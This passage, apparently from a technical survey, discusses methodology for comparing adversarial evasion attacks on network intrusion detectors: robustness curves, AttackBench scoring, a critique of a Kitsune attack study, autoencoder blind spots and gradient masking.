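An evaluator who has chosen a norm must still choose a budget. Suppose attacks A and B need the following distances to disguise each of five malicious flows that the detector catches when they are unmodified.

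| Flow | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Fails | 0.6 |

A is better on the first two flows and worse on the other three. The success rate at a given budget is the share of flows whose distance is within that budget.

| Perturbation budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 100% |

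An experimenter who tested only a budget of 0.3 would conclude that A is clearly stronger, and one who tested only 0.6 would conclude the opposite. Plotting a robustness curve for each attack, with the success rate or the remaining accuracy against the budget, shows both results and where the curves cross. For a minimum-norm attack, the curve takes almost no extra computation, because the experimenter only has to sort the distances.

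Curves for detectors can cross too. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* compared two image classifiers, PGD-AT and TRADES, both trained on adversarial examples. Under the basic iterative method with an L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), TRADES kept an accuracy of 56.8% and PGD-AT 48.3%. TRADES also did better on median distance (0.037 compared with 0.030). But PGD-AT was more accurate at a budget of 0.15, which readers could not have predicted from either of these usual single-number summaries.

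A crossing matters only if it falls within the range of budgets that the threat model allows. For example, if no plausible attacker could change a flow by more than 0.3, B's advantage at 0.6 is irrelevant. Reports should therefore mark the allowed range on the curve.

### Failures and averages

An average over successful attempts alone leaves out the hardest flows. In the example, A's mean distance over its four successes is 0.55, and B's mean over all five flows is 0.46. If A had also failed on flows 3 and 4, its mean would have fallen to 0.2, making it look much stronger even though it succeeded on fewer flows.

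Chen and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A one-step attack designed for L1 had an average L2 distance of 0.187, compared with 0.705 for Carlini-Wagner. But it succeeded in only 1% of attempts, while Carlini-Wagner succeeded every time.

One remedy is to count each failure as an infinite distance and report the median. A's distances are then 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and infinity, with a median of 0.9, while B's median is 0.4. The median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the flows, whereas a single failure makes the mean infinite. The median is also the budget at which the success rate reaches 50%.

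Comparing attacks at other points on the curve can give very different results. Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked their attacks on handwritten digits by the budget needed to bring accuracy below 1%, and gave attacks that never did so an infinite budget. DeepFool came 136th of the 192 attacks with an L2 objective. Its robustness curve fell almost vertically near zero because tiny changes were enough to make the model misclassify most images, but it never succeeded on the last few. They conclude that this "race to 0% accuracy" is a crude measure, and rank attacks by their whole curves instead.

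### Equal effort

An attack that runs for longer will often find smaller perturbations, so a fair comparison equalises the attacks' effort. Passes through the model are a better unit of effort than iterations, because one iteration can take more work in some attacks than in others. A forward pass calculates the output, and a backward pass calculates a gradient. A query budget limits the total number of passes.

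PGD with 100 steps uses about 200 passes from one starting point and about 2,000 from ten. JSMA needs a gradient for every output, which on a detector with 15 classes can mean one forward and 15 backward passes per step. A query budget of 2,000 passes therefore allows 125 steps of JSMA or 1,000 of PGD.

Sheatsley and colleagues include the effort in the cost of the attack:

**cost = ‖δ‖ + θ × computing time**

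The weight θ expresses how much the attacker cares about time. The argument for including time is that an attack lasting days is of little use in a real-time setting. However, the result depends on the hardware. With a θ of 2, a perturbation of 0.3 that takes 0.1 seconds scores 0.5, but on a machine twice as fast it scores 0.4.

Carlini and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They advise running an attack until doubling the number of steps no longer raises its success rate, because few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. The two recommendations serve different purposes.

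A fixed query budget is right for comparing two algorithms, but a test of a detector should let every attack run until it stops improving. Plotting attack success rate against the number of passes, at a fixed perturbation budget, covers both cases. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* includes such curves alongside the usual ones.

Each attack should also be tuned with the same number of trial settings, on flows that the final comparison doesn't use. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack's settings can change its success rate by an order of magnitude. If an experimenter tries 50 settings for a new attack and runs the others with their defaults, the new attack has an unfair advantage.

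### The per-sample worst case

Robustness curves compare attacks, but an operator usually wants to know how well the detector resists all of them. The per-sample worst case measures this by counting a flow as broken if at least one attack breaks it within the budget.

This number depends on which flows each attack breaks, and the separate curves don't show that. In the example, a budget of 0.4 lets A disguise flows 1 and 2, and B disguise flows 1, 2 and 3. The worst case is 60%, the same as B's own rate. If A's distances were instead 0.9, 0.9, failure, 0.2 and 0.2, A would disguise flows 4 and 5, while B would still disguise the first three. The worst case would then be 100%, although neither attack's robustness curve would change.

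Sheatsley and colleagues use a weaker combination that picks the single best attack at each budget. In the reordered example, it gives 60% at a budget of 0.4 because neither attack alone breaks more than three flows. The per-sample version is more realistic for a white-box attacker, who can test every altered flow privately and use whichever works.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-sample version partly because it prevents inconclusive findings, such as one defence being better against one attack and worse against another. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* shows that testing with a single attack can miss a large difference between defences. Under FGSM, PGD-AT and ADP, a defence that combines several networks, both kept an accuracy of 56.0%. Under the basic iterative method, PGD-AT kept 48.3% and ADP only 12.2%.

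Adding an attack can only raise the worst-case success rate or leave it unchanged, so a detector that faced ten attacks will tend to look worse than one that faced three. Every detector has to face the same set of attacks, with the same limits on effort.

### A benchmark for ranking attacks

*AttackBench* combines most of these remedies in one procedure:

1. It identifies each sample by a hash, a short code calculated from the sample's contents, so that later studies can check that they use the same ones.
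2. It places a counter around the model and allows 2,000 forward and backward passes per sample. After that, the counter returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack's program keeps running but can't make progress.
3. It keeps the smallest successful perturbation found at any point. Many programs return only their last attempt, which may be worse.
4. For fixed-budget attacks, it searches for the smallest successful budget by doubling or halving and then by binary search. The search shares the same 2,000 passes.
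5. It plots the remaining accuracy against the budget and calculates the area under the curve. A smaller area means a stronger attack.
6. It compares this area with that of a combined attack, which takes the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each sample.

The final score, called optimality, is:

**optimality = (*a* × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (*a* × ε₀ − area for the combined attack)**

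Here *a* is the accuracy on clean data, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attack breaks every sample. An attack that matches the combined attack scores 1, and one that breaks nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

In the original five-flow example, the combined attack needs distances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so ε₀ is 0.6. The clean accuracy is 1. The area under each curve equals the average distance, counting failed attacks and distances above 0.6 as 0.6.

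| | Distances, limited to 0.6 | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.16 / 0.22 = 0.73 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.22 = 0.64 |
| Combined | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.38 | 1 |

A has the higher optimality score, although B has the lower median and breaks all five flows. No single number, including optimality, can show that their curves cross.

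The ranking also depends on the hardest sample, because that sample determines ε₀. Suppose a sixth flow needs a distance of 2 under either attack. It doesn't distinguish the attacks, but it raises ε₀ to 2, so A's failure on flow 5 now counts as 2 instead of 0.6. The scores become 0.72 for A and 0.95 for B, which reverses the order. Some traffic flows may be impossible to disguise by changing only the features an attack is allowed to change. In that case ε₀ doesn't exist, and the experimenter has to choose and justify a cut-off.

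### What the benchmark found

*AttackBench* tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. It ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 models and a selection on four ImageNet models. (The paper reports 815 experiments, but the runs it lists add up to 650.) The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, with optimality as a percentage averaged over the five models. The success rates are for attacks with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

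| Norm | Attack | Success rate | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 100% | 98.4% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 99.8% | 93.2% |
| L1 | Elastic net (best version) | 100% | 70% |
| L2 | DDN | 100% | 92.9% |
| L2 | DeepFool (Foolbox version) | 98.6% | 40.6% |
| L∞ | APGD_t, a PGD variant with adaptive steps | 100% | 97.6% |
| L∞ | FGSM | 97.6% | 62.9% |

The success rates are almost identical, while optimality ranges from about 41% to 98%. Success rate and optimality can differ even more on a single model. Against a defence that obscures the gradients, the Foolbox version of DeepFool eventually fooled the model on every image, but its optimality was 0.9%. On an undefended model, it also had a 100% success rate, with 67.2% optimality.

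Implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. On the undefended model, five implementations of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack each succeeded on at least 99.5% of images, but their optimality ranged from 65.3% to 96%. For one PGD variant with an L1 objective, average optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the original code and about 26% with another library's version, which used five random starting points instead of one and so had fewer passes for trying smaller budgets. A paper therefore needs to name the library, version and settings as well as the attack.

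The scores have some limits even for images. The benchmark had to limit Carlini-Wagner to 2,000 passes, though it normally runs for much longer. Chen and colleagues gave both Carlini-Wagner and the elastic net attack up to 9,000 iterations per image, and the ranking might be different with that many. Optimality is also relative to the other attacks in the test, so a score of 98% is easier to get for L0, which had only six implementations, than for L2, which had 42. JSMA appears in the paper's list of attacks but not in its L0 results.

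### From images to intrusion data

*AttackBench* covers only image classifiers, though its method could be adapted to other data. Sheatsley and colleagues include network traffic in two of their seven datasets, NSL-KDD (41 features) and UNSW-NB15 (48 features). They conclude that an attack's relative performance depends heavily on the kind of data, the threat model and whether the model has had adversarial training. A ranking based on images is therefore weak evidence about which attack is strongest against an intrusion detector.

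Their results also suggest that some attacks are stronger than the familiar ones. On handwritten digits, the best L2 attack in their collection brought accuracy below 1% with half the budget that Carlini-Wagner needed, and the best L0 attack needed a 41% smaller budget than JSMA. If the same is true of network traffic, a per-sample worst case over the usual five attacks would understate what a white-box attacker could do.

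Adapting such a benchmark to detectors would require changing the dataset and making the program enforce the rules for fixed, dependent and whole-number features. Otherwise, the combined attack could include flows that cannot exist, and every other attack's score would depend on them. Detectors built from decision trees are a further problem because they provide no gradients for these attacks to follow.

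## What does a published comparison of four attacks on one detector show?

In 2019, Clements and colleagues ran FGSM, JSMA, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the elastic net attack against Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of autoencoders. They concluded that the elastic net attack was very effective and that the two older attacks, FGSM and JSMA, were weaker. Their published numbers only partly support these conclusions.

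### How Kitsune scores a packet

Mirsky and colleagues designed Kitsune to run on cheap devices such as home routers. It scores each packet rather than each flow. When a packet arrives, Kitsune calculates 23 quantities, such as the average packet size, over each of five time spans from 100 milliseconds to a minute, which gives 115 statistics about recent traffic. Older packets count for less. A packet's weight after *t* seconds is 2^(−λ*t*), so with λ = 1 it halves every second.

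KitNET, the neural network inside Kitsune, turns these statistics into a score in three steps:

1. It sorts the statistics into small groups that tend to rise and fall together, and gives each group its own autoencoder.
2. Each autoencoder rebuilds its group and reports the root mean squared error.
3. A final autoencoder tries to rebuild the list of errors, after min-max scaling. Its own error is the score.

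The final autoencoder learns which errors normally rise together, so an unusual combination can increase the score even when no single error is extreme. Kitsune raises an alarm if the score reaches the detection threshold, which is a multiple of the highest score in training.

Clements and colleagues used one of Kitsune's original test recordings. To make it, Mirsky and colleagues infected a security camera with Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, on a Wi-Fi network with nine such devices and three PCs. The recording contains 764,137 packets, with the first 52 minutes for training and the remaining 67 for testing.

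### The added layer and the detection threshold

The four attacks are designed for classifiers with one output per class, but KitNET produces a single score. Clements and colleagues rebuilt KitNET in a standard machine-learning library, checked that the new version's scores differed from the original's by less than a millionth on average, and added a layer with two outputs. With *S* as the score and *T* as the detection threshold, the outputs are *S* and 2*T* − *S*. They are equal exactly when *S* = *T*, so an attack that stops when the other output becomes the larger one stops when the score crosses the detection threshold.

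The researchers plotted the false alarm and miss rates for detection thresholds from 0 to 20, judged values between 0.05 and 1 suitable, and used 1 for the attacks. An operator who has only benign traffic couldn't choose a threshold this way, because calculating the miss rate requires labelled malicious traffic. A lower threshold would have shortened the distances for false alarms and lengthened those for evasions.

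The attacks had full access to the model and edited its scaled inputs directly. There was no common perturbation budget.

### Four attacks that always succeed

The first comparison used the same 1,000 randomly chosen benign samples for every attack and reported all four norms, which is better practice than in many later papers. The smallest value for each norm is in bold.

| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
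|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 108 | 10.8 | **1.8** |
| JSMA | 2.33 | 10.73 | 6.97 | 4.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 | 7.44 | **3.61** | 3.49 |
| Elastic net | **1.21** | **4.94** | 4.64 | 4.49 |

Every attack had a 100% success rate, so the attacks can be compared only by their distances. The elastic net attack is best in two of the four norms. Clements and colleagues write that it also yields "very small values for all other norms", but its L2 distance is 29% larger than Carlini-Wagner's, and its L∞ distance is at least 2.5 times FGSM's. Their preference for the elastic net attack therefore depends on their view that L0 suits network security best.

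The elastic net attack's lower L0 is also less impressive than it looks, because L0 counts every changed feature, however small the change. Carlini-Wagner, like the elastic net attack, relies mainly on one large change, but it leaves tiny changes elsewhere. Its L1 norm exceeds its L∞ norm by 3.95, which is an average change of only 0.04 in each of the other 99 features. The elastic net attack resets such small changes to zero.

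A later experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. It varied β, the elastic net attack's penalty on the total change, and every run in its table had a success rate of 100%.

| β | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.61 | 5.95 | 3.64 |
| 0.001 | 33.34 | 5.06 | 3.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 3.86 | 3.73 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 |

The number of changed features (L0) falls from about 97 in the first row to about 1 in the third, while the L2 distance rises by only 2.5%. Undoing Carlini-Wagner's smallest changes and checking the detector's output again might have removed most of its disadvantage in L0.

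FGSM's L∞ norm of 1.8 is almost certainly a misprint for 1.08. FGSM changes every feature by the same amount, so with 100 features, an L1 norm of 108 means a change of 108 / 100 = 1.08 per feature. The L2 norm gives the same result, 10.8 / √100 = 1.08. The correction doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the elastic net attack's L∞ distance 4.2 times FGSM's. Clements and colleagues kept the 1.8 in their revised text. Kitsune normally has 115 features, but FGSM and Carlini-Wagner both changed exactly 100, which suggests that the version tested had 100 inputs.

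All four attacks made large perturbations, with an average L∞ norm above 1 for each attack. With min-max scaling, a norm above 1 means that at least one feature moved by more than its entire training range.

### Success on 4% of the samples

The second comparison used the 1,000 inputs with scores closest to the detection threshold.

| Attack | Success rate | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
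| FGSM | 4% | 100 | 78.00 | 7.79 | 0.78 |
| JSMA | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100 | 22.00 | 8.50 | 5.61 |
| Elastic net | 100% | 8.74 | 21.71 | 8.14 | 3.60 |

FGSM has the shortest average L2 distance, but that average covers only the roughly 40 samples on which it succeeded. Those samples may have been the easiest to attack, and Carlini-Wagner might have needed much less than 8.50 on them. If each failure counted as an infinite distance, FGSM's median would be infinite.

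The success rates are better evidence that FGSM and JSMA are weaker, but FGSM also made smaller changes than the two successful attacks. It moved each feature by 0.78, while they moved at least one feature by an average of 3.60 or more. Clements and colleagues searched randomly over each attack's settings. The search presumably included larger steps for FGSM, but they don't list the settings they tried. A plot of FGSM's success rate against its step size would show whether the attack was weak or just more tightly limited.

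Of the two attacks that always succeeded, the elastic net attack produced smaller perturbations in every norm, so this table supports it more strongly than the first table does. But it should not have beaten Carlini-Wagner in L2, the norm that Carlini-Wagner minimises. Carlini-Wagner's search probably stopped early or had poor settings, and if so, part of the elastic net attack's lead exists only because Carlini-Wagner was run poorly.

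Clements and colleagues also compare the two tables and conclude that the attacks in the first "perform much better" and that the perturbations in the second are all larger. The claim about perturbations is wrong even for the printed numbers, because FGSM's L1, L2 and L∞ norms and the elastic net attack's L∞ norm are smaller in the second table.

The larger problem is that the first experiment used random samples, while the second used inputs selected for being near the detection threshold. This selection probably made the second task easier, so the real difference between the tasks could be even bigger than the difference in the tables. It's hard to be sure, because a neural network's score can be close to the threshold without a small change to the input being enough to move it across. Using random samples in both experiments would have avoided the problem.

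### Evasions or false alarms?

The paper calls the first set "integrity" attacks, which it defines as making malicious traffic evade detection, but these attacks were run on benign samples, which don't need to evade detection. It calls the second set "availability" attacks, meaning attacks that make benign traffic raise an alarm, but its description of those samples refers to malicious inputs.

The labels are probably swapped, so that the first table measures induced false alarms and the second measures evasions. The distances fit this reading. Kitsune's autoencoders use a function that keeps their outputs between 0 and 1, so they can't reconstruct a feature with a value of 4.5. The error on that feature is at least 3.5, which could be enough to raise an alarm by itself. Evading detection is harder because the attack has to reduce the error on every feature that contributes substantially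 to the score. This would explain why the elastic net attack changed about one feature in the first table and nearly nine in the second.

The printed formula for the added layer has a similar mistake. It labels the output *S* "benign" and the output 2*T* − *S* "malicious". With a score *S* of 1.5 and a detection threshold *T* of 1, the "benign" output is 1.5 and the "malicious" output is 0.5, so a packet that should raise an alarm counts as benign. If the code had the same labels, an attack aimed at the "benign" output would have raised the anomaly score, causing a false alarm instead of evading detection. The formula alone can't prove that this happened.

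The distinction changes the paper's main message. If the labels are reversed, FGSM evaded detection on 4% of the samples and JSMA on none, not 100%. In that case, the changes to one or two features caused false alarms, and even the best attack had to change nearly nine features to evade detection. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) nevertheless lists the experiment as an integrity attack. Alatawi avoids this ambiguity by counting a success only when the model classifies an altered attack sample as normal.

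### Extra tuning and stray numbers

After comparing the four attacks, Clements and colleagues tuned the elastic net attack further. They tried many values of *c*, the weight given to changing the detector's verdict, and settled on 450. They then varied β, and the best setting for L1 reduced the L1 norm from 4.94 to 3.86.

This doesn't bias the first table, which has the results from before the extra tuning. But comparing 3.86 with Carlini-Wagner's 7.44 would be unfair, since Carlini-Wagner didn't get the same tuning. The paper also doesn't mention a separate set of samples for tuning, so the improved figure may be slightly optimistic.

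Two of the success rates from this experiment are ambiguous. In a column headed "Success (%)", the entries fall from 100 at a β of 1 to 0.84 at 20, 0.08 at 50 and 0 at 100. If each run used 1,000 samples, 0.84% would mean 8.4 successes, which is impossible. The two values are probably fractions, meaning 84% and 8%. This affects the choice of β, because a setting that works 84% of the time may still be useful.

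Clements and colleagues claim in their abstract that an attacker can fool the detector by modifying "as little as 1.38" input features on average. That number appears in none of the tables. The elastic net attack's averages are 1.21 in the first comparison, 8.74 in the second, and 1.09 or 1.01 at the best settings in the tuning experiment. The abstract of the version published by the IEEE in 2021 still gives 1.38. That figure is close to the averages for false alarms, but the abstract's mention of "malicious inputs" suggests that the claim concerns evasions, for which the attack's only reported average is 8.74.

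### Which conclusions survive?

The experiment does show that an attacker with full access to KitNET's inputs, and no limit on the size of the changes, can reverse its classification. Carlini-Wagner and the elastic net attack did so on every sample in both tables. That is a real weakness, but a 100% success rate is easy to reach without a limit, and the average changes were several times a feature's normal range.

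The elastic net attack also changed the fewest features in both comparisons, though its advantage over Carlini-Wagner may come largely from resetting tiny changes. The first table does not support the claim that it was the best attack overall. In the second, it was the better of the two successful attacks, but the doubts about Carlini-Wagner's settings make that result less certain.

Only the second table gives good support for the claim that FGSM and JSMA are weaker. The two tasks plausibly differ in difficulty, but the size of the difference is unknown. If the paper had included each sample's original class, original score and distance under each attack, readers could have drawn robustness curves and compared the attacks on identical samples, which would have settled most of these questions.

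In their summary, Clements and colleagues call adversarial machine learning "a realistic threat" to such detectors, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They acknowledge that changes to the feature vector don't correspond directly to changes in the traffic, and that they didn't examine the effect on the receiving machine.

### Was the Mirai recording too easy?

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) later raised a different problem with the experiment by comparing Kitsune with a very simple rule on the same Mirai recording. The rule counts packets in a sliding ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the clean counts) below the lower quartile or above the upper one.

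| Detector | Detected at 0.1% false alarms | Detected with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet-count rule | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The rule works because the infection is so obvious. When the attack starts, after 74 minutes, packet frequency changes sharply and all benign activity seems to stop. The paper notes that this doesn't mean the rule is a good detector of Mirai in general, or that Kitsune is a bad detector of other attacks.

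This recording limits what we can conclude from the 2019 distances. If its malicious packets are unusually far from benign ones, an evasion will need an unusually large change. A quieter intrusion might start much closer to the detection threshold. And since the recording contains a single infection, 1,000 malicious packets from it amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

*ZT-SDN* (2024) reports a more favourable result for KitNET. It tested KitNET and three other anomaly detectors on four datasets from MAWI, a collection of real internet traffic, and only KitNET consistently raised no false alarms. But the comparison counted only how much benign traffic each detector correctly accepted or wrongly flagged. A detector that never raised an alarm would have matched KitNET's result, so the test provides little evidence of how well KitNET detects attacks.

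### Blind spots without an attack

An autoencoder can also miss anomalies that nobody has altered. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for linear autoencoders, which only multiply and add. Suppose normal traffic has two scaled features that are always equal, such as (0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.7). A linear autoencoder can compress each pair to its average and output that average twice. It rebuilds (0.4, 0.6) as (0.5, 0.5), with an error of 0.1. But it rebuilds (50, 50) perfectly, although no normal sample is near that point.

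The general proof has the same structure. A linear autoencoder with a middle layer of *d* numbers learns a flat, *d*-dimensional surface through the data and reconstructs every point on that surface without error. The surface extends forever, so it includes perfectly reconstructed points arbitrarily far from the training data. In experiments with nonlinear autoencoders, Bouman and Heskes found similar regions of near-perfect reconstruction beyond the training data and between separate clusters of it.

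Kitsune is probably safe from the most extreme version of this failure, because its outputs are limited to values between 0 and 1 and can't match an input of 50. The limit doesn't prevent the failure in gaps between clusters inside the normal range, so the nearest input with a low score may not resemble benign traffic. A minimum-norm attack might find such an input, and the resulting distance would then reflect a flaw in the autoencoder rather than how closely the malicious sample resembles normal behaviour.

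Blind spots also weaken the common argument that anomaly detectors can recognise attacks nobody has seen before. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested this on flows, first by removing one family of attacks at a time from the training data of four classifiers. Average detection of the missing family ranged from 22.8% to 76.2%, although the same models caught at least 90.9% of attacks from families they had been trained on when those attacks were altered at budgets up to 0.2. An autoencoder trained only on benign flows, with its threshold set for 1% false alarms, did not close that gap.

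### Tests on altered traffic

Some later studies change the traffic instead of the feature vector. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) tested Kitsune this way on data that included the Mirai recording. It reports one evasion rate for the original malicious packets and another that also includes the packets the attack adds. Suppose 80 of 100 original packets pass as benign, but only 10 of 50 added ones do. The first rate is 80% and the second is 60% (90 of 150). The second rate better indicates whether the operator would notice something, since added packets can also raise alarms.

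*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) studies an autoencoder that reads 235 packets at a time as a black-and-white image, with one row per packet. Its attack, a version of FGSM, changes only the part of the image that encodes the time between packets. The attack clearly shifted the reconstruction error while the altered image stayed in memory. After the image was converted to a packet file and back, the error returned almost to its original value, because timestamps must be whole microseconds and can't run backwards.

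They propose two extra detectors to catch such attacks. The first measures how much of the reconstruction error falls in the timing columns, and flagged 99.7% of 39,058 altered images with two false alarms. The second looks for unusual timing patterns in the packets, and flagged 98.6% of 1,342 altered samples with one false alarm.

These rates don't show how well the detectors would catch altered traffic that exists as packets and still evades the autoencoder. The first detector was tested only on images in memory, and the second on packet files in which the attack had mostly lost its effect. The printed attack formula also moves the image towards a higher reconstruction error, but evasion requires a lower one, so the direction of the attack is unclear here too.

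The pooled rate also obscures poor results for one smart light bulb, where the first detector caught only 28% of the altered port scans and 24% of the altered service scans. The detector missed only 111 images in total, so these two groups can't have contained more than about 154 images, too few to affect the pooled rate much. Bunzel and Siwakoti also assume that the attacker doesn't know about either detector, and they note that an attacker who optimised against the detectors could do better.

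## Does a low success rate show that a detector is robust?

Suppose an attack alters 1,000 malicious flows that a detector had caught, and 40 of them now evade it, a success rate of 4%. If those 40 stay within the perturbation budget and the experiment's other rules, at least 40 of the original flows are vulnerable. For each of the other 960, either no permitted change would evade the detector or this attack failed to find one. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve, and a low rate doesn't by itself show that the detector is robust.

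A confidence interval doesn't remove this doubt, because it estimates how often the same attack would succeed on other flows. A better attack might succeed on 90% of those flows.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, makes the same point about perturbation size. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of 0.5 shows that the smallest successful perturbation is at most 0.5, but a security guarantee requires a lower bound on that size.

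### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can expose a failed attack.

| Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|
| PGD succeeds at least as often as FGSM | PGD recalculates the gradient after each step, so it can correct a bad first direction |
| Success never falls as the budget grows | Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one |
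| A very large budget gives 100% success | The attack could turn the malicious sample into a benign one |
| Doubling the iterations changes nothing | If success still rises, the attack stopped too early |
| White-box attacks beat transfer attacks and attacks without gradients | An attacker with full access could run those attacks too |
| Random noise does worse than either | Noise ignores the model, so if it finds more errors, the other attacks are missing some |

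A failed check can come from a coding error, such as those AttackBench found in published attack programs, or from an attack poorly suited to the model. In a study of UNSW-NB15 traffic, discussed in the next section, success rates sometimes fell as the budget grew, and FGSM succeeded more often than PGD on timing features.

The 100% check needs adjusting for intrusion detectors, because an attack that is allowed to change only some of the features may fail to disguise a flow even with an unlimited budget. The experimenter can run the check once with the attack allowed to change every feature, only to test the attack program.

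Testing with random noise is informative mainly when the noise fools the detector. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per sample, but they point out that if a system fails on one in a billion random trials, a million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Results from *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* show how much the choice of attack matters. The table gives the share of malicious flows that a convolutional network still detected. SimBA, the last attack, needs only the detector's score. It moves one feature at a time up or down by the full budget and keeps the change if the score falls.

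| Attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| FGSM, transferred | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| PGD, transferred | 99.7% | 75.8% |
| PGD, white-box | 97.0% | 22.0% |
| SimBA | 90.9% | 18.7% |

An experimenter who tried only transfer attacks would have reported that the network still caught three quarters of the flows at a budget of 0.5, when it actually caught about a fifth.

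SimBA also did better than white-box PGD, a result that fails one of the checks. PGD ran for only 10 steps, so it may have stopped too early. The mix of flows could also explain the result, because botnet and web-attack flows, on which the neural networks were least robust, made up 11% of SimBA's sample and under 2% of PGD's. Running both attacks on the same flows, and PGD for 20 steps as well as 10, would help separate the two explanations.

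Passing every check still doesn't prove that a detector is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their list.

### Gradient masking

An attack that follows gradients can fail even when small successful perturbations exist, because the gradients are useless for finding them. This is called gradient masking. Goodfellow's definition covers gradients that are too small, are too noisy or point in the wrong direction.

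Gradient masking can happen by accident. Suppose a detector converts its raw output *z* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and the attack program calculates the gradient from the difference between that probability and 1. For a malicious flow with a *z* of 20, the probability is about 0.999999998, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM changes nothing and the experimenter records a failed attack. A detector that is almost perfect on clean data may be this confident about many flows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data and traced the problem to the limits of computer arithmetic. A third network failed the budget check because its attack results did not change steadily as the budget grew.

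Rounding the inputs has a similar effect. Goodfellow gives the example of a staircase function:

***h*****(*****x*****) = ceil(*****cx*****) /** ***c***

Here "ceil" means rounding up. With *c* = 10, an input of 0.39 becomes 0.4 and an input of 0.41 becomes 0.5. The output is flat between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a change of 0.02 in the input still moves the output by 0.1. The rounding makes the model's weakness harder to find with this attack but doesn't remove it.

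A decision tree's output changes only in such jumps. PGD therefore has no gradient to follow through a random forest, whether or not the forest is robust.

Researchers who suspect masking usually have to design a stronger attack to confirm it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring how much masking a network has, rather than just whether it has any, so that researchers could compare networks without building a new attack for each one.

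### Adapting the attack to the defence

The experimenter designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. If the defence includes a rounding step, the attack can apply the step when calculating the output but ignore it when calculating the gradient. If the defence is random, the attack can average the gradient over many random draws.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the claimed accuracy of every one. Almost all the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an older defence without changing it for the new one. The successful attacks were generally simpler than those in the original papers. No single strategy worked on all thirteen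 defences, and Tramèr et al. conclude that the design of such attacks can't be automated.

One common mistake was a loss function that didn't match the attacker's goal. In the two-stage design from the first section, classifiers examine each flow and an autoencoder then checks any they label benign. If an altered flow scores 0.5 below the classifiers' detection threshold and 0.2 above the autoencoder's, a loss that adds the two margins gives −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3. The attack looks successful, but the autoencoder still raises an alarm. Using the larger margin, 0.2, as the loss correctly shows that the flow is detected. A low success rate for an attack that adds the margins would partly reflect the experimenter's choice of loss.

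In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, tried to automate at least the diagnosis. Their program looks for six problems.

| Indicator | What it detects | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or impossible to calculate | Approximate the component that causes the problem |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the sample | Average over random variations |
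| Silent success | The attack found a successful perturbation but returned a failed one | Keep the best result |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last 10 steps | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The altered sample fools a substitute model but not the real one | Attack the full defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

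Silent success affected the PGD programs in all four of the most widely used attack libraries at the time.

Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defended image classifiers whose original evaluations had used weak attacks. Accuracy under those attacks ranged from 32% to 95%. Fixing the attacks lowered it to between 0% and 9%. An adversarially trained model kept 48% accuracy and triggered no indicator. Each test used 100 images, so a measured accuracy of 0% is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 3.7%, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may still exist when no indicator triggers.

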